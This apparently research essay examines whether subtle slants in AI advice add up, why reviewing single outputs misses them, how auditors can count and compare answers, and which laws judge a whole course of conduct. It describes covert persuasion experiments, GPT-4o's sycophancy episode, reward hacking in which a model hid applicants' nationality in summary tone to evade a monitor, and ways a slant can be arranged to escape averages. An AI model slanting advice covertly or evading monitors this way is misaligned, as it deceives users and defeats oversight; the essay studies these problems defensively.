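Small influences accumulate if each adds to the remaining effect of earlier ones. They fade if people drift back to their old views. They saturate if the first few points change the customer's view and later ones change it little. Other sources can also cancel them, such as a newspaper article she reads that criticizes the fund's fees.

Researchers could tell these apart by comparing customers of a slanted assistant with customers of an even-handed one:

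| Possibility | Gap between the groups while the slant continues | Gap after the slant stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | Keeps widening | Remains |
| Fading | Levels off | Shrinks |
| Saturating | Levels off | Remains |
| Cancelling | Smaller among people who hear the other side | Shrinks if they keep hearing it |

An ideal trial would randomly assign people to different numbers of slanted answers and survey them repeatedly, including after the answers stopped. It should not give everyone a random mix of slanted and even-handed answers, because earlier answers may change how people react to later ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows with simulated decision-makers that randomizing one decision at a time can bias the results if, for instance, people gradually come to rely on an algorithm too much or tire of its alerts.

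### Slanted writing suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that tended to suggest text for one side. The slant affected both what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

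*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias. Warning them before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports. One explanation is that people write the biased views themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers using such an assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones it offers.

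These experiments tested only one writing session and surveyed people right afterwards, so they do not show whether a year of slanted suggestions would have more effect than a single session.

### Adding up within one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how claims add up within a conversation. AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argued for British policy positions in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and moved people about 10 points.

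If the claims caused the effect, the first 12 contributed more than twice as much as the next 25, which looks like partial saturation. But the researchers had also slowed the AI down, and they cannot explain why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, in which case most of the claims would have no effect on that person. Accurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones, so an assistant that only tells the truth is not obviously at a disadvantage.

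### Manipulative cues and changes of mind

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them read one-sided cards, a third talked with the model that had only a hidden goal, and a third with the one that also had instructions to use manipulative cues. Among people who initially leaned the other way, these shares switched to the side the cards or the model favoured:

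| Topic | One-sided cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers counted cues only in the public-policy conversations. There, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies that contained one, but the rise from 46% to 49% could easily be chance. The rise in finance could easily be chance too, although the instructed model was better there at strengthening preferences people already had. In health, the instruction led to more switching. So the number of cues did not consistently predict changes in people's beliefs and choices.

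Individual cues did not predict changes of mind in a simple way either. People changed their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting. The counts of cues are also uncertain, since the grading model graded 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of difficult ones.

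A text full of manipulative cues can therefore fail to persuade, and a text without them can succeed. A reviewer may still be right to reject the manipulative text, because trying to frighten someone into a decision is objectionable even if it fails. Measuring beliefs would not fully solve the problem, because people may change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points, but the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

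In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Each participant also had only one session, so the study does not test whether small influences add up.

### How much remains later

Several experiments asked people for their views again after a delay:

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
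|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) | One week | 21% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) | One month | 36–42% |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), pilot test | Three weeks | 58% |
| The same pilot test | Nine weeks | 16%, no longer statistically significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Typically ten months | About 14% |

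The differences between the studies partly reflect their topics and methods. The first tested whether a five-minute chat could reduce hostility between supporters of rival American parties, while the second and last used arguments about British political issues. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found effects on moral judgments after about two weeks, but says that only longer studies can show whether such effects persist, strengthen or fade.

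*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the pilot test, whose chatbot is the most like the savings assistant. If a user brought up social media, one version described its benefits for mental health and did not volunteer the harms, while the other gave both sides. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, and the one-sided version initially shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). After nine weeks, the difference was 0.03.

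If people kept 40% of a conversation's effect each month, monthly conversations of equal strength could never add up to more than about 1.7 times the effect of one. But at that rate almost nothing would remain after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9 points of an original 12.9. Perhaps most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If those lasting parts added up, many conversations could eventually change someone's views considerably. A follow-up after one conversation cannot show whether they add up, because a second conversation might have a smaller lasting effect than the first.

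### Repeated use over weeks

A few trials have followed people through weeks of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers randomized only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how long to talk, so growing dependence might have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

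Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide better evidence about repetition. They adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked with one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

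At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this increase was slightly faster with the warm versions. A month of use therefore weakened one effect and strengthened another. However, much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may not have built up steadily. Moderately warm versions also appealed to people more than the warmest. The trial tested friendliness, though, and slanted information might have different effects.

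*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) reports that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions. This would be direct evidence of accumulation, but it is weak because the study had only 120 participants and the recovery rate comes from a disease-spread model that already includes a term for repeated exposure.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

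The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing whether covert persuasion accumulates. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

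Eight weeks of covert argument moved people 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was growing.

Some results from the trial may help explain why the effect was so small. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had raised a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. This pattern is consistent with the influence fading, but people's own behaviour determined who was in each group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they changed their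 views no more. The effect may saturate, or it may have been too small for the comparison to detect.

Users in the covert-influence group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would risk losing more users.

But this study barely tested whether many small influences add up, because most people received so few. Four in ten never saw basic income mentioned, and the average user had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The savings customer, by contrast, asks about investments a hundred times, and each question gives the assistant a chance to influence the customer. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. The study provides good evidence that a general chatbot with a restrained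 secret instruction has little effect on political views, but much weaker evidence about a specialized adviser that people consult for help with a decision.

### When other sources push back

A sceptic could say that all this is to be expected, because people have existing opinions and limited attention, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and competitors. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such obstacles have historically limited lasting changes in opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove them. Participants in the eight-week trial went on with their ordinary lives, so its small result already includes any counteracting effect of other sources.

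Other sources can protect the savings customer even if they do not cancel the slant exactly. Suppose her reading has convinced her there is only a 5% chance that the provider's fund is better. A year with the assistant that would otherwise take her from 50% to 87% would now take her from 5% to about 26%. She would think better of the fund than before, but she would probably leave her savings where they are.

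This protection depends on the other sources favouring the opposite view to the assistant's or giving her strong evidence. If they merely vary, some customers will hear more good about the fund and others more bad, but the assistant will still shift the average. Consulting several chatbots may not help much either, because they may share the same bias. *IssueBench* (2025) tested language models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on political issues and found strikingly similar biases across models on most issues. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger for a subject that people hear about from many independent sources than for a financial product they discuss mainly with one assistant.

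### One person and a million voters

Small influences have to build up in a customer's mind to change her a lot, but they can shift a population without building up in anyone. If a million people each had one conversation that moved them slightly on average, the population would shift even if a second conversation would have added nothing. It would matter that the influence wore off only if this happened before people acted.

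Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and a proposal would lose by 49.6% to 50.4%. If they all use an assistant that raises support among its users by one percentage point, 10,000 people change sides and the proposal wins by 50.6% to 49.4%. If only a fifth of them use it, 2,000 people change sides and the proposal still loses. In both cases, most voters would have voted the same way without the assistant, and nobody could identify the ones who changed sides because of it.

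Velez and colleagues also estimate that their covert chatbot would have shifted the result by one percentage point in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. They still accept that effects as small as the one they found on attitudes could matter in a close election. They expect a smaller effect on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election, where people hear more from other sources and have firmer views.

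The savings company could benefit in the same way. If the slant led one in a hundred of its million customers to move their savings, 10,000 people would move them, even though the average customer's opinion of the fund had hardly changed. Even the eight-week trial, with 2,566 people in its main comparison, could barely distinguish its effect on attitudes from zero. A company could run a similar trial on its own customers, but outsiders would find this much harder. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that they know little about how providers configure their assistants or what the aggregate effects are. An election also has no control group of voters who used an even-handed assistant.

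## What review of single outputs can and cannot detect

Trials that measure an assistant's effect on people require weeks and thousands of participants, so most oversight looks only at what the assistant writes. A reviewer can find a slant as slight as the savings assistant's in that writing only by comparing answers with each other.

### Why a perfect reviewer can still fail

Suppose a reviewer must determine whether she is checking the savings assistant or an even-handed one. She sees one question and one answer at a time, and passes or fails each answer.

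1. Her verdict depends only on the question and the answer.
2. The two assistants can give exactly the same answers to any question, although in different proportions.
3. All of those answers are acceptable, so a competent reviewer passes them.
4. So she passes everything that either assistant writes.
5. So her verdicts cannot tell her which assistant she is checking.

The reviewer's ability makes no difference to the verdicts. A team of experts with a month for each answer would reach the same ones, and so would a program that checked each of the hundred million answers a million customers receive in a year.

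She could do slightly better by guessing. If the two assistants are equally likely at the start and she guesses "slanted" whenever an answer favours the provider's fund, she will be right 55% of the time, the best anyone can do with one answer. But she could not run a review this way, because she would reject half of an even-handed assistant's good answers.

Asking for an explanation of a single output would not help either. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares online services to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. It proves that a dishonest service can always find an innocent explanation for a single decision, because some innocent rule would have led to the same decision. A user can expose the lie only by comparing several decisions, and even this had a low chance of success in the paper's tests.

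The second premise does not hold for cruder manipulation. If a chatbot tells a customer that everyone her age already owns a particular fund, it has said something an even-handed assistant never would, and a reviewer can fail it on that answer alone.

### Faint traces in each answer

The argument also fails if the slant affects how the answers read and the reviewer gives scores instead of verdicts. Suppose she rates each answer's warmth towards the fund from 0 to 10, and the even-handed assistant averages 5.0 and the slanted one 5.2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single answer that scores 5.9 could easily come from either, but the averages of a few hundred scores would probably reveal the difference. The JANUS experiments found this kind of shift in framing scores, which rose when a model had something to promote.

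Even pass-or-fail verdicts can contain some evidence of a slant if some answers are borderline. If a reviewer fails 1% of an even-handed assistant's answers and 1.5% of a slanted one's, someone who counted about 2,800 of her verdicts would have a good chance of noticing the difference. That person would detect the slant by adding up the verdicts, while the reviewer would still be judging one answer at a time.

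The savings assistant may leave no such trace. If it writes both kinds of answer exactly as an even-handed assistant would, the only evidence of manipulation is the proportion of each.

### Adding up small signals

*Sum-threshold attacks* (TsviBT, 2023) gives a simple model of the problem. Alice sends Bob a list of 100 numbers, each with a little random noise that Bob expects. The person relaying the list wants to increase its total without Bob noticing. Adding 100 to one number would be obvious, but adding 1 to every number raises the total by the same amount, and Bob can attribute each change to noise.

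The name refers to a mismatch: the effect depends on the sum of the changes, but Bob notices a change only if it passes some threshold by itself. In other cases the threshold belongs to a third party who has to be convinced. In the essay's example, a frog sues its owner for turning up the stove a little every day, but can't answer when the owner's lawyer asks for a single occasion on which the stove was certainly to blame.

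Bob could defeat this attack by adding up the 100 numbers. Suppose the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. Some of it is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only √100, or 10. But the attacker has moved the total by 100. In general, the effect of a consistent push on the total of *n* numbers grows in proportion to *n*, while the random noise in the total grows in proportion to √*n*.

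The same is true of the savings assistant. Compared with an even-handed assistant, it gives 0.1*n* extra favourable answers on average, while the number that an even-handed assistant gives has a standard deviation of 0.5√*n*:

| Answers | Extra favourable answers | Chance variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

### How many answers it takes

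Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an even-handed assistant and an 80% chance of catching a slanted one. If the even-handed share of favourable answers is *p*₀ and the slanted share is *p*₁, she needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

answers. The 1.645 comes from the limit on false accusations and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. With *p*₀ = 0.5, the formula gives these results for a customer who asks 100 questions a year and for a company with a million such customers:

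| Share favouring the fund | Answers needed | Time for one customer | Time for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 4 months | 12 seconds |
| 60% | 153 | 18 months | 48 seconds |
| 55% | 617 | 6 years | 3 minutes |
| 51% | about 15,500 | 155 years | 80 minutes |

So the company can easily find a slant that a customer could not find in her lifetime. A customer who counted a year's answers and applied the same 5% limit would catch even the 60% slant only about 62% of the time. She also has no witnesses, though the developer may have the logs. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter each other in front of others, who may see through it, whereas a chatbot usually flatters someone in private.

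*Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) states that the number of flips needed to tell a fair coin from a biased one grows in proportion to one over the square of the bias, whatever the test. Halving the slant in a set of answers therefore quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The paper also cites a theorem that an observer needs more memory states to tell two coins apart as the difference between them shrinks, even with unlimited flips. A reviewer who starts afresh with every answer has only one memory state, so giving her more answers does not help, but letting her keep a running count would.

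The calculation assumes that answers vary independently. If customers ask ten related questions in each conversation and the assistant tends to stick with the fund it mentioned first, ten answers from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate conversations. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same conversation, the auditor would need about 290 answers instead of 153.

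### What each wider view adds

A reviewer who sees the whole conversation can judge a reply by what came before it. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations, includes a strategy called "Dependency", in which a system makes itself seem like the user's only or best source of help. One sign is that the system withholds concrete solutions for two or more turns in a row. A single reply without a solution may just be a sensible request for more information.

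With a customer's full history, the reviewer can count how often something recurs and check whether the assistant returns to whatever swayed that customer before. Pooling many customers' answers gives her a much larger sample. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, using questions generated for different types of consumer. It put 207 questions on each of ten topics to three models, all now old, with a fresh chat for every question. GPT-4o had Tesla among its top five electric cars in 92% of its answers. Nobody would fail a single answer for recommending a Tesla, but the questions covered budgets, performance, the environment and much else, and GPT-4o recommended Tesla almost regardless of what the question was about.

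Outsiders can also pool answers by asking the questions themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) measured how often twelve models recommended sponsored products, using 100 trials per model in each experiment. That is enough to detect a model that recommends them most of the time, but it would miss a slant like the savings assistant's in nearly four out of ten tests. Outsiders may also test something that customers never see. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's interface for programmers. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both. The ChatGPT website's own product recommendations also changed a lot when the researchers repeated a question.

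Paired prompts can reveal a slant even if nobody knows what the even-handed share should be. Suppose an auditor invents two funds and asks each question in two versions, one saying the first fund is the provider's and the other saying the second is. Suppose also that the savings assistant favours the first fund in 60% of answers to one version and 40% of answers to the other. She needs about 77 answers to each version, or 154 in all, to detect this difference, hardly more than before. If the first fund really is better, its share should rise in both versions, but the difference between them should remain.

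She can't rely on one answer to each version, though. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) criticizes the common practice of comparing single answers before and after a prompt change, because either answer might have come out differently by chance. It compares the whole range of answers to each prompt instead. Swapping the names also detects only a bias that follows the provider's name. If the assistant prefers young funds and the provider's fund is young, the swap won't reveal that preference.

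Measuring effects on people can reveal influence that neither reviewers nor users notice. Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random, which gave them a baseline that is hard to dispute. Without steering, people should have picked a sponsored book about a fifth of the time. They also found that labelling books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. But an experiment can find only the effects it measures. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies, because they studied individuals talking with a model.

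### Choosing a baseline

An auditor who reads more answers can measure more precisely how often the assistant favours the fund, but not how often it should. If the fund's low fees justify favouring it 58% of the time, an assistant that favours it 60% of the time is slanted by only two points, and she needs about 3,700 answers to detect that. If reasonable people disagree about whether the right share is 50% or 60%, she cannot settle whether the assistant is slanted even with a hundred million answers.

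Rienecker and colleagues' audit illustrates the difficulty. It mainly tests whether a model recommends American and foreign options equally often, then compares some results with outside rankings. GPT-4o recommended American universities almost nine times as often as European ones. That looks slanted by either standard, since the ranking used in the audit has five European and four American universities in its top ten.

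The comparison for weekend trips is less convincing. Nine of GPT-4o's ten most frequent suggestions were American cities, whereas the ten cities with the most international visitors are all in Asia or Europe. But someone who asks in English about a weekend away may well live in the United States, which is far from Asia for such a short trip. The right baseline depends on who is asking, and that was often unclear from these short questions.

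An auditor could avoid some of these arguments by comparing the assistant with an earlier version of itself. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for changes in a model's behaviour that lets the auditor set how large a change to tolerate. Such a test can't reveal a slant that was there from the start, and its result depends on which earlier version she uses. If the company moves the assistant from 50% to 60% in ten updates of one percentage point each, every update may be within her tolerance when compared with the one before. If she compares the last version with the original, about 300 answers from each will probably reveal the change.

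### Looking for an unknown slant

So far, the auditor has known to count mentions of the provider's fund. Suppose Bob, in TsviBT's model, knows what the numbers should have been but not what the attacker wants. The attacker adds 0.3 to each number, which raises the total by 30, or three standard deviations. If Bob checks the total, he will probably become suspicious. If he instead adds up the squared errors, as a general check for unusually large ones, he will expect about 100, give or take 14, and the attack will raise the result only to about 109.

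One of the essay's readers comments that people can often guess what an attacker wants. This is true of the designed variant, where the obvious guess is that the assistant favours the company's own products. It is less true of the trained variant, which could be slanted towards almost anything.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use general tests to check whether two sets of answers come from the same model, without specifying how the answers might differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their best test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as model compression or a hidden watermark. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the versions Meta had published.

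They also note that some tests will eventually detect any difference between two models but may need an enormous number of answers. One of these looks for exact repetitions, which are very rare among long answers. Their best test compares texts position by position, so it needs fewer answers but can miss some kinds of difference. A positive result shows only that two models differ, and someone still has to find out whether the difference is a slant.

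A company can collect plenty of data about a model and still not measure the behaviour that matters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests before release had generally gone well and that users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Several training changes had also "looked beneficial individually" and may have caused the problem only in combination, so the company's review of its own changes had a similar weakness to per-output review.

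### Patterns that arise by chance

An auditor who tests an even-handed assistant for a hundred different slants, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, should expect about five false alarms. If she allows only a 0.05% chance in each test, the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests falls to about 5%. She would then need about 420 answers to detect a 60% slant. A company could easily collect that many, but one customer would need more than four years.

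It is much harder to show that a particular customer received slanted advice, because an impartial assistant would also give some 28,000 customers in a million advice as lopsided as hers in a year. To keep the chance of wrongly singling out even one of that million below 5%, the company would have to ignore everyone who heard fewer than 77 favourable points. Hardly any customers of the slanted assistant hear that many, so the company could be certain that its assistant is slanted and still find at most a few hundred customers in a million whose own records show that they received slanted advice.

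Reviewers who choose a test after looking through the records can mistake a chance pattern for manipulation. Any particular sequence of a hundred answers is extremely unlikely, and someone who looks long enough will find a rule that fits it. A simple precaution is to look for patterns in one half of the records and test them on the other half.

### Patterns that an average hides

A company that expected someone to count could keep the total balanced. Suppose twenty of the customer's hundred questions come when she is about to move money, which is when the answers matter most. The assistant could favour the fund in all twenty of those answers and in thirty of the other eighty, for a total of fifty.

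An auditor who compares the two kinds of question will find this immediately, but she has to think of comparing them. The assistant could vary its answers in many other ways, such as by the customer's wealth, mood or knowledge of finance. Ten such yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of situation, many of which will have too few answers for a reliable test. Counting is therefore enough to find a sum, but to find an arrangement the auditor needs some idea of how the parts fit together.

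### Rewarding only approved steps

If harmful patterns are hard to find, developers might try to avoid creating them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this purpose. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns the reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the reward requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

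Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over a whole task, so it can reinforce an early step just because that step helps a later one get a high reward. MONA rewards each step separately, based on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step actually leads to. Training therefore gives the system no incentive to set up a later trick.

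In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", and when she was listed as English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor penalized almost none of this, but the researchers detected the pattern by swapping nationalities. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

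The trick returned when the overseer based her approval on how a frozen copy of the decision-maker responded to each summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines another of the experiments, in which a system could block a camera to score twice. In the published results, the system cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model. With the best version of this model, the system never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. Heath attributes the low completion rate mainly to too little training, so it is weak evidence about how much a realistic overseer would reduce performance.

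MONA should help against an assistant that gives impartial advice for three months so that customers will trust it when it starts selling. The early advice earns no reward from later sales, so training would not reinforce it as a way to win trust. The friend Gorin describes, who gives good advice to prepare for a lie, follows the same kind of plan.

It would do little about the savings assistant's slant. If the overseer approves equally of both kinds of answer, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so a slant that the assistant picked up from its training data can remain. If she even slightly prefers favourable answers, a system that fully maximizes her approval will give only those, so a preference too small to notice in her individual ratings could turn a 60% slant into a 100% one.

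Sycophantic chatbots are an even clearer problem. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because each flattering reply earns its own reward. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that affirming users tends to score well in short-term evaluations. Yet the harm takes many replies to develop, as in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

The value of a chatbot's agreement depends on how often it disagrees, which a single reply does not show. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they realized it would validate any position, while one mental health professional defended its affirmation as healing. A far-sighted overseer might ask what would happen if the chatbot kept agreeing with a particular user, but she could not simply penalize agreement, because users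 are often right.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from MONA. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This could discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it also lengthens the period over which training rewards the model for influencing users, which is the risk Carroll and colleagues describe.

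A developer could instead reward larger steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. For the savings assistant, this might be a batch of several hundred answers, which an overseer could check for balance before approving any of them. She could then penalize a 60% slant without objecting to any individual answer. But a larger batch also gives the assistant more room for arrangements that she would not think to look for.

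## Laws that judge a course of conduct as a whole

An overseer who checks answers in batches could reject a batch without objecting to any answer in it. Courts already do something similar under several laws that define a wrong as a pattern of behaviour. A judge can condemn the pattern even if each act in it was lawful. These laws cannot settle whether a series can be manipulative, since a legislature can ban patterns for many reasons, but they show what people must know to apply such a rule.

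### The net impression of an advertisement

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Commission must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

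Courts judge an advertisement by its "net impression". In *Donaldson v. Read Magazine* (1948), a postal fraud case, the Supreme Court said that advertisements can mislead "although every sentence separately considered is literally true". The food company Kraft later advertised, truthfully, that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. The advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the advertisements were deceptive.

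The savings assistant also misleads with true statements, but the customer hears them over a year, never side by side. The word "practice" seems broad enough to include a year of answers. There is also some precedent for considering a long campaign's cumulative effect on people's beliefs. In 1977 another appeals court upheld an order that made Listerine's manufacturer correct its claims about colds in future advertisements, because decades of advertising had created a lasting false belief. However, the earlier advertisements made false claims, so the case supports a remedy for accumulated effects more than a finding of deception in a series of accurate answers.

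### Harassment

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. They ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment. Section 1 still had this wording in August 2026. Harassment of one person requires conduct on at least two occasions. Harassment is both a crime and a civil wrong, and the victim can claim damages for anxiety and financial loss. One defence is that the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances.

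The individual acts can be ordinary. Parliament's list of behaviour associated with stalking includes contacting someone and loitering in a public place. In *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors*, a solicitor sued his former firm over three hostile letters, and the Court of Appeal allowed the claim to proceed. Lord Justice Rix held that the course of conduct must amount to harassment, but each act need not (Craven, 2011, *Case Law Iqbal v Dean Manson harassment by letter*). His example was a stalker who walks past someone's door, or phones and hangs up, which may be neutral once but harassment when repeated. The Law Gazette's *Legal profession* adds that the test of the person's state of mind also applies to the course of conduct. The court thought that each letter was arguably harassing anyway, so the letters were an easier case than the savings assistant's answers.

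In 2005, Parliament added a subsection that covers someone who harasses two or more people in order to persuade anybody to do something they have no obligation to do, or not to do something they are entitled to do. One occasion per victim is enough, so campaigners who send one threatening letter to each of a company's employees could break this law. This is a useful precedent for the case where each savings customer asks only one question, because a court can consider the pattern without finding a single person who experienced all of it.

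Harassment is still much narrower than manipulation. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), Lord Sumption described harassment as persistent, deliberate, unreasonable and oppressive conduct that targets another person and causes alarm or distress. The savings customer feels neither, so she could not sue for harassment.

Courts have also dealt with automated systems. Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment* describes how British Gas sent Lisa Ferguson bills and threats for eight months although she had switched to another supplier. The company argued that the letters should count for less because a computer had generated them, and that she had to identify an individual directing them. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Lord Justice Jacob replied that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". He would judge what the company ought to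 have known by what a reasonable person would conclude from the whole history of its dealings with Ferguson. On that approach, a company could not excuse itself by saying that no employee had seen all the letters together. British Gas settled before a full trial, so the court decided only that Ferguson had an arguable case.

### Coercive control and hostile workplaces

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales. Prosecutors must prove that the accused repeatedly or continuously behaved this way towards a personally connected person, such as a partner, former partner or relative. They must also prove that the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim and that the accused knew or ought to have known it would. The effect is serious if the victim feared violence at least twice, or if alarm or distress substantially disrupted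 the victim's daily life.

It is lawful to ask a partner where she has been and to manage the household's money, but doing both for years while discouraging her from seeing friends may amount to the offence. The offence could also cover much of what philosophers call gaslighting. When the case rests on distress rather than fear of violence, the accused has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable. The offence does not cover a company's treatment of its customers.

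American employment law distinguishes patterns from single acts partly because of a filing deadline. A worker who complains of discrimination must usually file a charge within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), a Black railway worker complained of events that went back years. The Supreme Court held that each discrete act, such as a dismissal or refusal to promote, has its own deadline. But a hostile work environment claim usually concerns repeated conduct, and one incident may not be enough to sue over. If at least one act contributing to the hostile environment falls within the deadline, a court can consider the whole period.

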